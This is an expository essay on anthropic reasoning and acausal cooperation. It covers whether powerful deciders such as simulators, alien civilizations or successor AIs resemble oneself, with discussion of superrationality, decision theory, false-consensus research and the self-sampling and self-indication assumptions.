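# Anthropic reasoning about whether the minds that decide one's treatment resemble one's own

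## The question and the argument it rests on

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular observer in a particular place. Philosophers have used it to estimate how many people will ever live and how large the universe is. Some writers also use it to guess what minds that nobody has met are like, including minds powerful enough to decide what happens to humans.

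Suppose a civilization, B, discovers a weaker civilization, A, around a nearby star. B can destroy A and take its planets, or it can leave A alone and give up a modest amount of territory. A cannot retaliate, so by an ordinary count of gains and losses, B does better to destroy it. But B does not know that it is the strongest power in the region. An older and better armed civilization, C, may arrive in ten thousand years and face the same choice about B. If C never hears what B did to A, B's choice has no effect on C's. Could B's choice still be evidence to B of what C would do?

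Slate Star Codex's *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) is a short story about almost exactly this predicament. A newly built superintelligence named 9-tsiak concludes that it is very unlikely to be the first of its kind, and that any older rival would crush it. It therefore simulates the oldest superintelligence in the universe in order to negotiate a surrender. The simulated elder is frightened too. It is the oldest, but when it woke it had the same sort of data as 9-tsiak and could not believe that it was. The elder then describes a simpler case, in which two star systems a thousand light years apart have civilizations at about the same stage. A superintelligence that wakes in one system cannot tell whether the other has already produced a rival, because the news would take a thousand years to arrive. Each faces about a 50 percent chance of annihilation, and each would be safer if both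 had a policy of sparing the weaker party. 9-tsiak accepts the bargain and extends it to living species that might one day build superintelligences of their own. The story contains most of the elements of the argument, though it is not evidence about real civilizations.

Call a mind a decider if its choices settle what happens to some other, usually weaker, mind. Three kinds of decider matter here:

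- A simulator is a mind or civilization that runs a computation containing other minds.
- A stronger civilization is one like C, which might reach a weaker one across space.
- A successor mind is a later mind that earlier ones produce, such as a descendant, a brain emulation (software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain) or an artificial intelligence.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever entities have preferences that dominate at the largest scale. He counts simulators, advanced civilizations and the superintelligences that humans may build as possible members, and points out that only the human-built superintelligences depend directly on what humans do.

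### The five steps

In the voice of someone who accepts it, the argument runs as follows.

1. I should reason as if my mind were a random draw from all minds.
2. So my traits are probably common.
3. The minds that could decide my treatment come from the same population.
4. So they probably share my traits, including how I would treat a weaker mind.
5. My own choice about weaker minds is therefore evidence about theirs.

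Step 1 is a rule for reasoning about one's own place in the world. Philosophers dispute its exact form, and the main candidates are the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* illustrates the rule with a soul that will wake up in one of at least 100 billion human bodies, roughly the number of *Homo sapiens* who have lived so far. The soul finds that it is one of the first thousand people trying to influence the creation of superintelligent AI, which the author expects to outweigh everything else in history. A random draw would land among those thousand about once in 100 million tries. The author treats this coincidence as a strong reason to suspect that the world is a simulation.

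That example is in tension with step 2, the claim that one's traits are probably common. Everyone has some traits that are plainly rare. The claim is more plausible for a trait whose frequency one does not know, since a random draw is more likely to turn up a common trait than a rare one. Whether a mind would spare a weaker mind is such a trait, because nobody has measured how common it is among the minds in the universe.

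Step 3, that deciders come from the same population as oneself, is a substantial assumption. Bostrom discusses a similar one, that any superintelligence humans build will be one more draw from the distribution of motives that existing superintelligences have. He thinks this inference is very shaky, because the existing ones may not all descend from humanlike civilizations, and humanlike origins may lead to unusual values. The same doubts apply to any decider. Deciders also have power, and whatever process gave it to them may have favoured unusual minds.

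The conclusion in step 4 gives someone who would spare a weaker mind a reason for hope, and someone who would exploit one a reason for fear. The conclusion is about conduct, which requires more than agreement about right and wrong. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* argues that very different civilizations, if each tried to give the answer that most others would give, would converge on the judgment that stealing is bad, because no civilization can function without stable expectations about who controls what. This argument starts from what civilizations need to survive, so it does not use the random draw in step 1. But the paper adds that a civilization can recognize a norm and decline to follow it, so a decider might know that destroying the weak is bad and destroy them anyway.

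Step 5 moves from belief to action. According to *It’s a ‘superrational’ extension of the proven optimality of cooperation*, an agent that treats weaker agents well thereby insures itself against bad treatment by stronger ones, provided that the stronger ones reason in the same way. Unlike ordinary insurance, this involves no contract or payment, so the protection depends entirely on the likeness between the agents.

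### What "resembling me" can mean

Two minds can be alike in at least four separate ways. They may have the same experiences. They may have the same values, meaning that they want the same things. They may decide in the same way, using the same procedure to get from wants and beliefs to an act. Or they may be in the same situation, with the same knowledge and the same powers over others.

Two minds can match in one of these respects and differ in the others. 9-tsiak is in the same situation as the human commander of an expedition that has just found an inhabited planet. Both can destroy a weaker party that poses no danger to them, and neither knows whether a stronger power exists. But the commander is tired and homesick, and 9-tsiak need not feel anything like that. She wants her crew to get home, while 9-tsiak wants as much as possible of a variable called A, which its makers defined in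 a 3.9 Mb file. She follows standing orders, whereas 9-tsiak calculates probabilities and payoffs. Someone who saw the commander spare the planet would learn very little about what 9-tsiak will do next.

A difference in values alone can reverse a choice. A commenter on the Slate Star Codex story imagined two superintelligences that both want paperclips. One values each additional paperclip less than the last, so it has good reason to accept a guaranteed half of the universe. The other values every paperclip equally, so it would prefer a 50.001 percent chance of the whole universe to a certainty of half. One would therefore make peace and the other would go to war, even if they faced the same odds and calculated in the same way.

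A mind's situation can matter just as much. According to a comment under the online essay *Acausal normalcy*, a being that knew it was all-powerful would probably have no interest in this kind of cooperation, though uncertainty about its own rank would reduce the problem. The elder in the story agrees to spare others only because, when it wakes, it cannot tell whether it has an elder of its own. If it knew it had none, the bargain would lose its appeal, even if its values and reasoning stayed the same.

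Step 5 depends mainly on whether other minds make decisions in the same way as one's own. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique of Bostrom's paper, identifies this as a weak point in any scheme where distant civilizations coordinate only by modelling one another. Radically different civilizations might have different decision theories or background assumptions, and then the choice of one would be poor evidence about the choice of another. So a person could establish through steps 1 and 2 that her kind of experience is common and still have no grounds for step 5, unless she also had some reason to think that minds with similar experiences make decisions in similar ways.

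### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The idea that one's own choice can be evidence about another's is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately, without knowing each other's choice. Suppose each player starts with 1 unit and can either keep it (defect) or give it up so that the other player receives 3 (cooperate). The table shows what each player ends up with, your payoff first.

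| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

You finish 1 unit better off by defecting, whatever the other player does, so game theorists call defection the dominant strategy. Yet two players who both defect get 1 unit each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

The other player could be an exact copy of you, in identical surroundings. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* compares this case to two identical deterministic computer programs playing each other. The programs must produce the same output, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Only two cells of the table remain, with payoffs of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

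People disagree about whether this should change your choice. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects. Your choice doesn't affect your copy's. If you assign probability *p* to your copy cooperating, you expect 3*p* from cooperating and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, from defecting. Defecting is 1 unit better at every value of *p*, so the CDT agent defects, and her copy does too.

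An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. News that she had cooperated would mean that her copy had too, for a payoff of 3, while news that she had defected would mean a payoff of 1, so she cooperates. Defenders of CDT reply that she is confusing a sign of a good outcome with a means to it, since whatever the copy does, she would get 1 unit more by defecting. Defenders of EDT can answer that agents who defect for that extra unit reliably end up with less.

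The argument can also work when the other player is merely similar to you. Suppose they match your choice with probability *q*, whichever choice you make. Cooperation then has an expected payoff of 3*q*, and defection has an expected payoff of *q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*, so the EDT agent cooperates if *q* is greater than two thirds. Evidential correlation is the degree to which one agent's choice is evidence of another's, without any causal link between them. Oesterheld observes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that trivial differences, such as a forgotten childhood memory or the typeface of the instructions, hardly weaken this correlation, while differences that affect the agents' reasoning do.

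Superrationality is the practice of choosing on the understanding that agents who reason as you do will choose as you do. Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term in 1983, using "super" to mean inclusive, as in "superorganism". He compared the choice to a school sum. Pupils work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choosing the answer, and each can expect everyone else who works it out correctly to get 39 too. Similarly, if sound reasoning leads to cooperation, everyone who reasons soundly will cooperate.

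Oesterheld adapts Hofstadter's own experiment to show how this works in a group. Twenty participants receive the same letter, which tells them that they think alike about odd problems. Each can cooperate, which adds $2 to every other participant's payoff, or defect, which adds $5 to her own, and each cares only about her own bank account. If everyone defects, everyone gets $5, and if everyone cooperates, everyone gets 19 × $2, or $38. A lone defector among cooperators does best, with $43. In a group this size, a modest correlation is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. If a participant's cooperation raises the probability that each other participant cooperates by more than 5/38, about 13 percentage points, she can expect to gain more than the $5 she forgoes. The example also shows that people can decide in the same way without sharing values, since each participant wants money in a different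 account.

A CDT agent can sometimes avoid the poor outcome. In another of Oesterheld's cases, the agent learns a day ahead that she will be copied overnight and will then play against the copies. She would commit in advance to cooperate, because her commitment that day causally affects what every copy will do. Civilization B in the opening example can't do the same, because C is not a future copy of B and no commitment B makes can causally affect it.

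Philosophers also haven't settled which theory is right. Oesterheld, who finds the case against CDT more convincing, cites a survey published in 2014 that asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of your choice. About 30 percent gave the answer that CDT implies, and about 20 percent gave the other.

This dispute affects only step 5 of the argument. Steps 1 to 4 are factual claims about how common a trait is, where deciders come from and how they would behave, so neither their truth nor the support for them depends on which decision theory one holds. Step 5 needs a decision theory because evidence that a choice provides about other minds gives an agent a reason to make that choice only if she counts such evidence in its favour. If B follows CDT, it can accept the first four steps, and even agree that its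 treatment of A would be informative to an onlooker, and still destroy A. If B follows EDT, it has a reason to spare A, although A can do nothing for B in return and B can do nothing for C. The strength of that reason depends on how closely B's choice correlates with C's. Oesterheld does not think that decision procedures in practice are often as alike as the thought experiments assume, and even if he received a letter like Hofstadter's, he would not regard his own reply as settling what the others had written.

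## Inferring other minds from one's own

In Step 2, I infer that a trait is probably common because I have it. This is induction from a sample of one. Philosophers argued about such inferences long before anyone proposed treating oneself as a random draw from all minds, usually when asking how anyone knows that other people have minds.

### The argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known answer in 1865. He knew that, in his own case, a bodily event regularly led to a feeling, which led to certain behaviour. In other people he could observe only the bodily event and the behaviour, but these followed each other as regularly as they did in him, so he inferred that the feeling was there too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes his two grounds, that other people have bodies like his and that they show the outward signs that feelings cause in him.

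According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* (2005), this argument from analogy prevailed until about the middle of the twentieth century, when many philosophers came to think it inadequate. One of their main objections was that it generalizes from a single case. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, quotes a version of this objection by the philosopher John Dupré, who imagines someone coming across a radio and concluding that all hard rectangular objects make complicated noises. The radio was unusual, but she couldn't tell that from the radio alone. Similarly, I can't tell whether my mind is typical by examining only my own mind.

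A. J. Ayer replied that each of us has observed many links between mental states and behaviour, in many different situations. But all of those links are in the same person, just as thousands of measurements of one oak are all data about one tree.

Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson accepted that the argument rests on a single case, but replied that one case is enough if it establishes a causal link. If a certain state of my brain causes pain in me, I can expect the same state to cause pain in you, because like causes have like effects. Hyslop warned against the reverse principle, that like effects have like causes. Two minds might both spare a weaker party, one out of sympathy and the other out of fear of something stronger.

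Benham thinks the objection confuses the size of a sample with how representative it is. A chemist can learn about gold in general from one lump, because lumps of gold hardly vary. Benham says an argument from analogy gets its strength from the relevant similarities between the two things compared, so a single well-matched case can give it some support.

These replies support Mill's argument better than they support step 2. Mill could observe other people's bodies and behaviour, but nobody has observed a simulator or a distant civilization, so we have no similarities to count and no reason to think that whatever causes my conduct is present in them. The main rival to the argument from analogy infers minds as the best explanation of behaviour, so it also needs some behaviour to explain. For a decider that nobody has observed, we can only generalize from one case, and the strength of that generalization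 depends on how much minds vary.

### What one case is worth

Even a single case is evidence. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, imagine a woman who draws a blue chip from an urn of unknown contents, while her fiancé does not draw. Her estimate of the percentage of blue chips should be higher than his.

How much higher her estimate is depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose both started with a uniform prior, meaning they thought every proportion of blue chips, from none to all, equally likely. His estimate is the average of those proportions, 1/2. An urn with a higher proportion of blue chips was more likely to produce the blue chip she drew, so she weights each proportion *p* by *p* itself. Her estimate is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*, which is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

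The same calculation applies to a trait you find in yourself, if you count as a random draw. With a uniform prior over the share of minds that have the trait, finding it in yourself raises your estimate of that share from 1/2 to 2/3. More generally, if *s* of the *n* minds you have examined have the trait, Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Many traits come in more than two varieties. Suppose there are *K* types of mind, and every way of dividing the population among them is equally likely. Before you examine yourself, the expected share of each type is 1/*K*. Afterwards, the expected share of your own type is 2/(*K* + 1). If *K* is 100, that share rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent, so you should still expect about 98 percent of minds to be of other types. Step 2 therefore holds if "common" means more common than you would have guessed without examining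 yourself, but not if it means usual.

How you divide minds into types can change your estimate even when the question stays the same. Suppose you start with a uniform prior over the share of minds that would spare a weaker one. Finding that you would do so raises your estimate that another mind would from 1/2 to 2/3. Now suppose instead that there are 100 types of mind, 50 of which would spare the weaker party, and that your prior is uniform over how minds are distributed among the types. You again start at 1/2, but finding that you belong to a sparing type raises your estimate only to 51/101, or about 50.5 percent.

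The difference comes from how unsure you were about the share at the start. If *m* is your first estimate and *V* is the variance of your beliefs about the share, your own case raises the estimate by *V*/*m*. The uniform prior has a variance of 1/12, which gives a rise of 1/6. With the 100 types, you were already fairly confident that the population was an even mixture, so *V* was small and you learned little from one more case. Gold is the opposite extreme. If you know that either every lump has some property or none does, and think the two equally likely, finding one lump with the property raises your estimate from 1/2 to 1. To learn much from step 2, a person needs some reason to think that minds resemble lumps of gold in this respect.

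A person also has evidence from other people. Suppose she knows 20 others, 10 of whom share her trait. If she leaves herself out, the rule of succession gives a probability of 11/22, or 50 percent, that the next person has the trait. If she counts herself, it gives 12/23, or about 52 percent. If she lacked the trait, it would give 11/23, or about 48 percent. Her own case therefore makes a difference of only 1/23, or about 4 percentage points, compared with 33 points if she knew nobody else. In general, the difference is 1/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the number of other people observed.

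Oesterheld makes a related point about values in reply to a critic who would give weight only to his own, because he can't know how common any others are in the universe. Oesterheld answers that the critic doesn't know how common his own are either. If everyone on your planet had your values, you would be justified in giving little weight to any other specific set. But people on Earth care about many different things, so some other values are probably about as common here as yours, and you have no prior reason to think yours are more common elsewhere.

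Observing other people tells one less about deciders. All humans share an ancestry and a planet, so if minds elsewhere are very different, 21 humans who agree may count as little more than one independent observation. Every calculation here also treats the person doing it as a random draw from the population in question, but unlike the woman at the urn, who could have drawn any of the chips, nobody picks at random which mind to examine from the inside.

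### False consensus

People use themselves as a guide to what others are like, and psychologists have measured how much they do so. *The “False Consensus Effect”* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) describes four studies with Stanford undergraduates. In the first, 320 students each read one of four stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a supermarket asks a shopper for permission to use his filmed remarks in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would take each option, then said which they would take themselves. In the third study, 104 students imagined that an experimenter had asked them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". In the fourth, an experimenter actually asked 80 students to do this, and they could refuse without losing course credit. The table gives the students' average estimates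 of how many people would choose the first option in the stories or wear the board.

| | Estimate by those who chose it | Estimate by those who did not | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four stories** | 65.7% | 48.5% | 17.2 |
| **Sandwich board, imagined** | 61.4% | 30.4% | 31.0 |
| **Sandwich board, real request** | 62.2% | 33.0% | 29.2 |

The second study asked 80 students about their own habits, traits and expectations, and about those of college students in general. On 32 of 34 items, students who put themselves in a category thought it was more common than the other students did. For example, students who expected someone to discover extraterrestrial life by the year 2000 thought that this expectation was relatively common. Later work has supported the effect, which Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect* describes as reliable across 115 hypothesis tests.

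When two groups give different estimates, at least one group is wrong, but that does not mean that anyone reasoned badly. When the experimenter made the real request, 48 of the 80 students, or 60 percent, agreed to wear the board. Those who agreed had estimated 62.2 percent, which was almost exactly right, so the error was mostly in the estimates of those who refused.

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reexamined the data from these studies and argued, as Krueger and Clement report, that the students were right to consider their own choices common, since even a sample of one should substantially affect an estimate. The rule of succession supports his argument. Under this rule, a student who knows nothing about her peers should estimate that 2/3 of them would wear the board if she would, and 1/3 if she would not. This 33-point gap is larger than any in the table. But the standard is lenient,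 because the students did know something about their peers. If they had known how 20 others responded, the gap should have been about 4 points.

The psychologists Krueger and Clement accept that some projection is sensible, because most people hold the majority view on most questions. In their example, 70 percent of filmgoers like each of two actors and 30 percent like each of two others. If these tastes are independent, the preferences of 65 percent of filmgoers correlate positively with the actors' real popularity, and those of only 8 percent correlate negatively. Krueger and Clement wanted to know whether people project more than such facts justify.

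Krueger and Clement gave 122 students at Brown University 40 statements from a personality inventory. Each student agreed or disagreed with every statement and later estimated what percentage of adults would agree with it. The students' own answers correlated with their estimates at 0.35, which could reflect sound induction. But their answers also correlated, at 0.16, with the errors in those estimates (the estimate minus the true percentage). So students tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they themselves agreed with, relative to the others. Krueger and Clement regard this correlation with error as the irrational part. It did not diminish when they warned students about the bias, showed them the true percentage after each estimate, or did both.

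In a further experiment, the bias persisted even though students had the responses of 20 randomly chosen people who had all given the same answer. An earlier study by Krueger and a colleague had found the bias in students' judgments about the general population and their own sex, but not in their judgments about groups they did not belong to.

Someone who wonders how a decider would treat her will probably start by imagining what she would do in its place. These experiments suggest that she will give her own answer more weight than one observation warrants, and that warning her may not prevent this. She is probably more likely to make this mistake if she thinks of the decider as a mind like her own than as an alien one.

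### Hofstadter's players

Unlike those studies, Hofstadter's 1983 experiment asked people how they would treat others when treating them well meant giving something up. He invited 20 friends and colleagues to play the game that Oesterheld later adapted. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so a player who expected most people to choose as she did was right only if she defected. This kind of inference works for people in the majority, but a cooperator may have had no way to tell from her own thinking that she was in the minority. A person who would spare the weak, and therefore hopes for a merciful decider, could also be in a minority without knowing it.

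One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, explicitly assumed that he was typical. He predicted that a third of the players would cooperate, and he defected. His forecast was good, since six of the other 19 cooperated. The rule of succession gives the same forecast for a defector who knows nothing about the other players. But if Buresh had cooperated, the rule would have given a forecast of two thirds.

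Buresh used himself as a sample to forecast what the other players would do, but took that forecast as fixed when he made his own choice. With the $2 and $5 stakes in Oesterheld's version, a player who expects a third of the other 19 to cooperate whatever she does can expect about $17.67 from defecting and $12.67 from cooperating. If she lets the forecast change with her choice, as in superrational reasoning, cooperating is worth about $25.33 and is the better option.

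This second result depends on her knowing very little about people like herself. Cooperating is worthwhile only if her own choice shifts her estimate of the share who cooperate by more than about 13 percentage points. If she had already seen how four people from the same group chose in an earlier round, the shift would be 1/7, or about 14 points, which is still enough. If she had seen five, it would be 1/8, or 12.5 points, and she would do better to defect.

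## What self-sampling and self-indication say about how common one's mind is

The calculations in the last section used the share of minds that have a trait and ignored how many minds there are. Nobody knows how many minds the universe contains, and hypotheses about them usually differ in the total number as well as the mix of kinds. Philosophers disagree about what it means to treat oneself as a random draw when the total is uncertain. The same discovery about my own mind can raise my estimate of how common such minds are under one of their two main rules and lower it under the other.

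### The two rules

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the actual observers in your reference class, the set of observers you regard yourself as a sample of. Bostrom proposed this rule in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000) to replace several earlier "anthropic principles" that he considered inadequate.

His main illustration, in the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, is a world consisting of a dungeon with 100 cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90 percent confident that her cell is blue. If all the prisoners bet on blue, 90 percent of them win, whereas only about half would win by tossing coins. If they all hold the same degree of confidence, 90 percent is the only figure at which a bookmaker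 cannot guarantee a profit from the group.

The prisoner knows the share and infers something about herself. Step 2 runs the other way, from a fact about oneself to an unknown share, so it needs Bayes' theorem. Suppose each hypothesis *w* about the world specifies the number of minds in the reference class, *N*, and the number of those that are of some type *T*, *n*. You find that you are of type *T*. Under SSA, the probability of this finding was *n*/*N*, so:

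P(*w*, given that I am *T*) ∝ P(*w*) × *n*/*N*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, you work out the right-hand side for every hypothesis and divide each result by their total.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers in your situation that they imply. The population as a whole drops out of the formula:

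P(*w*, given that I am *T*) ∝ P(*w*) × *n*

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compares the two rules at length in his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022). He counts only observers who have exactly your evidence, including every memory and sensation. Counting all minds of type *T* gives the same answer if each had the same small chance of having your exact evidence, because that chance cancels out.

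Another case from Bostrom's chapter gives different answers under the two rules. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails, it creates one man, with a black beard. On heads, it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You are one of the men created, and your room is dark. Under SSA, the probability of tails is 1/2. When the light comes on and you see that your beard is black, the probability rises to 2/3, because tails guaranteed a black beard and heads gave you only an even chance of one. Under SIA, the probability of tails in the dark is only 1/3, since heads produces twice as many people who could be you. Seeing the black beard then raises it to 1/2.

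In Carlsmith's picture of SIA, you are one of a vast crowd of possible people, and each person God creates is another chance for him to create you, so your existence is evidence that he created many. In the SSA picture, you were going to exist in any world that contained someone with your evidence, and chance determined only which member of the reference class you would be. Carlsmith finds neither picture very satisfying and thinks the formulas matter more.

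Bostrom also proposed a version of SSA for observer-moments, which are short stretches of a single observer's experience. You reason as if your present moment were a random draw from all the observer-moments in its reference class, so the formula stays the same except that *n* and *N* count moments. *Forecast for the Next Eon* justifies the change on the grounds that some observers live longer than others or spend more of their lives awake.

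The usual test case is Sleeping Beauty. She goes to sleep on Sunday, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he wakes her on Monday only. If it lands tails, he wakes her on Monday, erases her memory of it, and wakes her again on Tuesday. There is only one observer in either case, so her uncertainty about the day can be represented by counting moments but not by counting observers. When she wakes, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 if her reference class contains only these awakenings, and SIA gives it 1/3. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) likewise notes that SSA leads to "halfer" answers and SIA to "thirder" ones.

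Counting moments instead of minds can change what "common" means. Suppose one mind of my type lives for 100 years and nine other minds live for 10 years each. My type makes up 10 percent of the minds but about 53 percent of the experience. The observer-moment version gives the second figure, but someone who wants to know whether a given decider resembles her needs the first.

### Share and number

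Suppose I think two possible worlds are equally likely. World A contains 100 minds, 90 of them like mine. World B contains 10,000 minds, 1,000 of them like mine. Then I learn which kind of mind I have.

Under SSA, a random draw would have turned out like me 90 percent of the time in world A and 10 percent of the time in world B, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of A. Under SIA, I compare how many minds like mine each world contains. World A has 90 and world B has 1,000, so the odds are about 11 to 1 in favour of B.

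| | Before | After, under SSA | After, under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of world A** | 50% | 90% | 8% |
| **Expected share of minds like mine** | 50% | 82% | 17% |
| **Expected number of minds like mine** | 545 | 181 | 925 |

The expected share of minds like mine is 82 percent under SSA (0.9 × 90 percent plus 0.1 × 10 percent) and about 17 percent when the same sum uses SIA's probabilities. So SSA raises the expected share of minds like mine but lowers their expected number, and SIA does the opposite.

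Step 2 needs the claim about share. Knowing that 1,000 minds are like mine doesn't help me predict what a decider will do when the decider is far more likely to be one of the 9,000 that are not.

The 82 percent also follows from the rule in the last section, where one's own case raises the estimated share by *V*/*m*. Here *m* is 0.5 and the variance *V* is 0.16, so the estimate rises by 0.32, from 50 to 82 percent. The earlier calculations therefore used SSA. Under SIA, my existence alone favours the larger world by 100 to 1, which cuts the expected share from 50 percent to about 11. Learning my type then raises it to 17. My own case is still evidence that my type is common, but this rise is too small to offset the earlier drop.

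The two rules agree if the worlds are equally large. If world A also has 10,000 minds, 9,000 of them like mine, both rules favour it by 9 to 1. In a similar case from Carlsmith, God creates ten people whichever way a coin lands. If it lands heads, one of them gets a red jacket and the rest get blue ones. If it lands tails, all ten get red jackets. Under either rule, a person who finds herself in a red jacket should give heads a probability of 1/11.

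SSA and SIA can agree on the expected share of minds like mine even when the possible worlds differ in size. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, with either 100 or 10,000 minds, of which either 90 percent or 10 percent are like mine. Under SIA, I should be 99 percent sure that the population is large, while under SSA I should stay at 50 percent. But the expected share is 82 percent under both, because the share doesn't depend on the size of the population. In the first example, minds like mine were scarce in the larger world. If I reverse this, so that 10 of 100 minds are like mine in the small world and 9,000 of 10,000 are in the large one, the expected share is about 90 percent under SIA, compared with 82 percent under SSA.

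*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives a statistical argument for treating one's own traits as evidence of how common those traits are. In its example, Alice was born in Wales, has spent her whole life in a jail cell, and knows that countries exist but not how many people live in them. Each Welsh person had the same tiny chance of being Alice, so the probability that she exists is proportional to the number of Welsh people. If she exists, the probability that a random selection picks her is 1 divided by the total population. Multiplying the two gives a probability proportional to the Welsh share of the population. If Wales and the United States are the only countries, and Alice starts with a uniform prior over the Welsh share, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales has the larger population from 1/2 to 3/4.

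Alice's birthplace is not direct evidence about the total population. But Brewer and colleagues add that a person's prior beliefs usually link size and share, in which case evidence about one is indirect evidence about the other. For minds, the link could be positive or negative. A population could be huge because one kind of mind spread across many worlds, or because thousands of kinds arose separately. Under SIA, I can't get from my own case to step 2 without a view on which is more likely.

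### The doomsday argument and other costs of SSA

The best-known objection to SSA is an argument about human extinction that the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived in the early 1980s and the philosopher John Leslie first published. Ćirković introduces it in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You draw a ball from one of the urns, without knowing which, and get number 7. You should now be almost certain that you drew from the urn with ten balls.

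The same reasoning applies if we replace the balls with people in order of birth. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, assumes that about 60 billion humans have been born so far. For simplicity, he considers only two possible totals for all humans who will ever be born, 200 billion and 200 trillion. A random human would be among the first 60 billion 30 percent of the time in the short history and 0.03 percent of the time in the long one. So under SSA, finding yourself among them favours the short history by 1,000 to 1. If you had given the short history a 10 percent chance beforehand, you would now give it about 99 percent.

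Olum, a physicist, uses SIA to block the conclusion. A long history contains 1,000 times as many people, so it was 1,000 times as likely to include you. This exactly cancels the lower chance that you would be so early in it, and your estimate stays at 10 percent. Both histories have the same number of people among the first 60 billion, so under SIA you have no reason to change your estimate.

A person who relies on SSA for step 2 can't easily dismiss the doomsday argument. In the two-world example, she gets 82 percent by lowering the probability of world B because of the 9,000 minds there that are unlike hers. The doomsday argument lowers the probability of the long history because of all the people in it born after us. If she doubts that she can learn about the future this way, she should also doubt that she can learn this way that other minds resemble hers. This doubt doesn't apply when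 the worlds are equally large, since SIA then gives her the same answer.

SSA may also give us little reason to expect many successors with minds like ours. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* points out that if later people are too different from us to belong in our reference class, the doomsday argument no longer predicts extinction, but it still predicts that few people like us will come. The argument therefore implies that we will have either few successors or successors unlike us.

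The rule has stranger results. In a case from Bostrom that *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* retells, Adam and Eve are the only people, and they know that having a child would lead to billions of descendants. To get a deer without hunting, Adam resolves with Eve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Suppose the chance of a deer is ordinarily 1 in 10,000, and a child would lead to 10 billion people in all. Under SSA, the fact that they are the first two people favours a world without descendants by 5 billion to 1. Adam should therefore think the deer is about 500,000 times as likely to come as not.

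Bostrom admitted in his thesis that the self-sampling assumption (SSA) has consequences more counterintuitive than the doomsday argument. He designed a modified version to avoid them, but it depends on how one chooses the reference class. He has also argued that Adam would be right to expect the deer, though Adam's plan would not cause it to appear. Ćirković adds that even if this were backward causation, it would not produce the contradiction of a time traveller who kills his own ancestor, because nothing Adam learns lets him undo the conditions of his own reasoning.

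These replies defend SSA's consistency, but they don't make the forecast about the deer any easier to believe. The case is especially awkward for someone who accepts the whole five-step argument. If she gets step 2 from SSA and step 5 from evidential decision theory (EDT), she has accepted both parts of the reasoning for Adam to stay in bed. Carlsmith shows that an agent who combines SSA with EDT would pay for the chance to form intentions like Adam's.

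SSA also favours solipsism. If I am the only mind, a random draw was certain to pick me. Carlsmith observes that this favours solipsism over a world of 100 billion observers by a factor of 100 billion, so a person who had given solipsism one chance in a billion would end up thinking it about 100 times as likely as the larger world. In Brewer and colleagues' framework, solipsism is likewise the hypothesis that best fits the fact of being a conscious human, although they call the evidence weak. If solipsism were true, step 2 would hold because all minds would be like mine, but there would be no decider for step 3 to place among them.

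### Two presumptuous philosophers

The standard objection to SIA is another thought experiment of Bostrom's. In it, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates that the evidence supports equally. Both imply a finite universe, but the first contains a trillion trillion observers and the second a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, since the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely than the first.

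In *Another presumptuous philosopher*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) reverses the case. Humans have established that they are alone in the universe and have removed every risk of early extinction. The two remaining theories differ in how long the universe will last, and so in how many people will ever live, with the same numbers as before. A philosopher who accepts SSA interrupts the physicists to say that the theory with fewer observers is a trillion times more likely. Neither philosopher would see any reason to interrupt in the other's case. Häggström concludes that the pair of cases shouldn't push anyone towards either rule.

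Olum had already answered Bostrom with a different change to the original case. Häggström reports that Olum imagines the physicists' own principles making a theory less probable in proportion to the size of the universe it implies. SIA then just restores the balance between the theories. Bostrom and Ćirković dismissed this example as far-fetched, but Häggström isn't sure they were right to.

Carlsmith accepts that SIA's verdict against the physicists is a bad result, but thinks SSA's results are worse. SIA favours the larger universe only if, for all you know, you could be one of the extra observers. If you know that you are on a planet at the centre of the universe, and the larger theory only adds people at the edges, SIA leaves the physicists' odds unchanged, while SSA shifts them. SSA can also make a person nearly certain how a fair coin will land before it is tossed, if the outcome will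 determine how many people come to exist. Carlsmith finds this harder to accept than overconfidence about cosmology.

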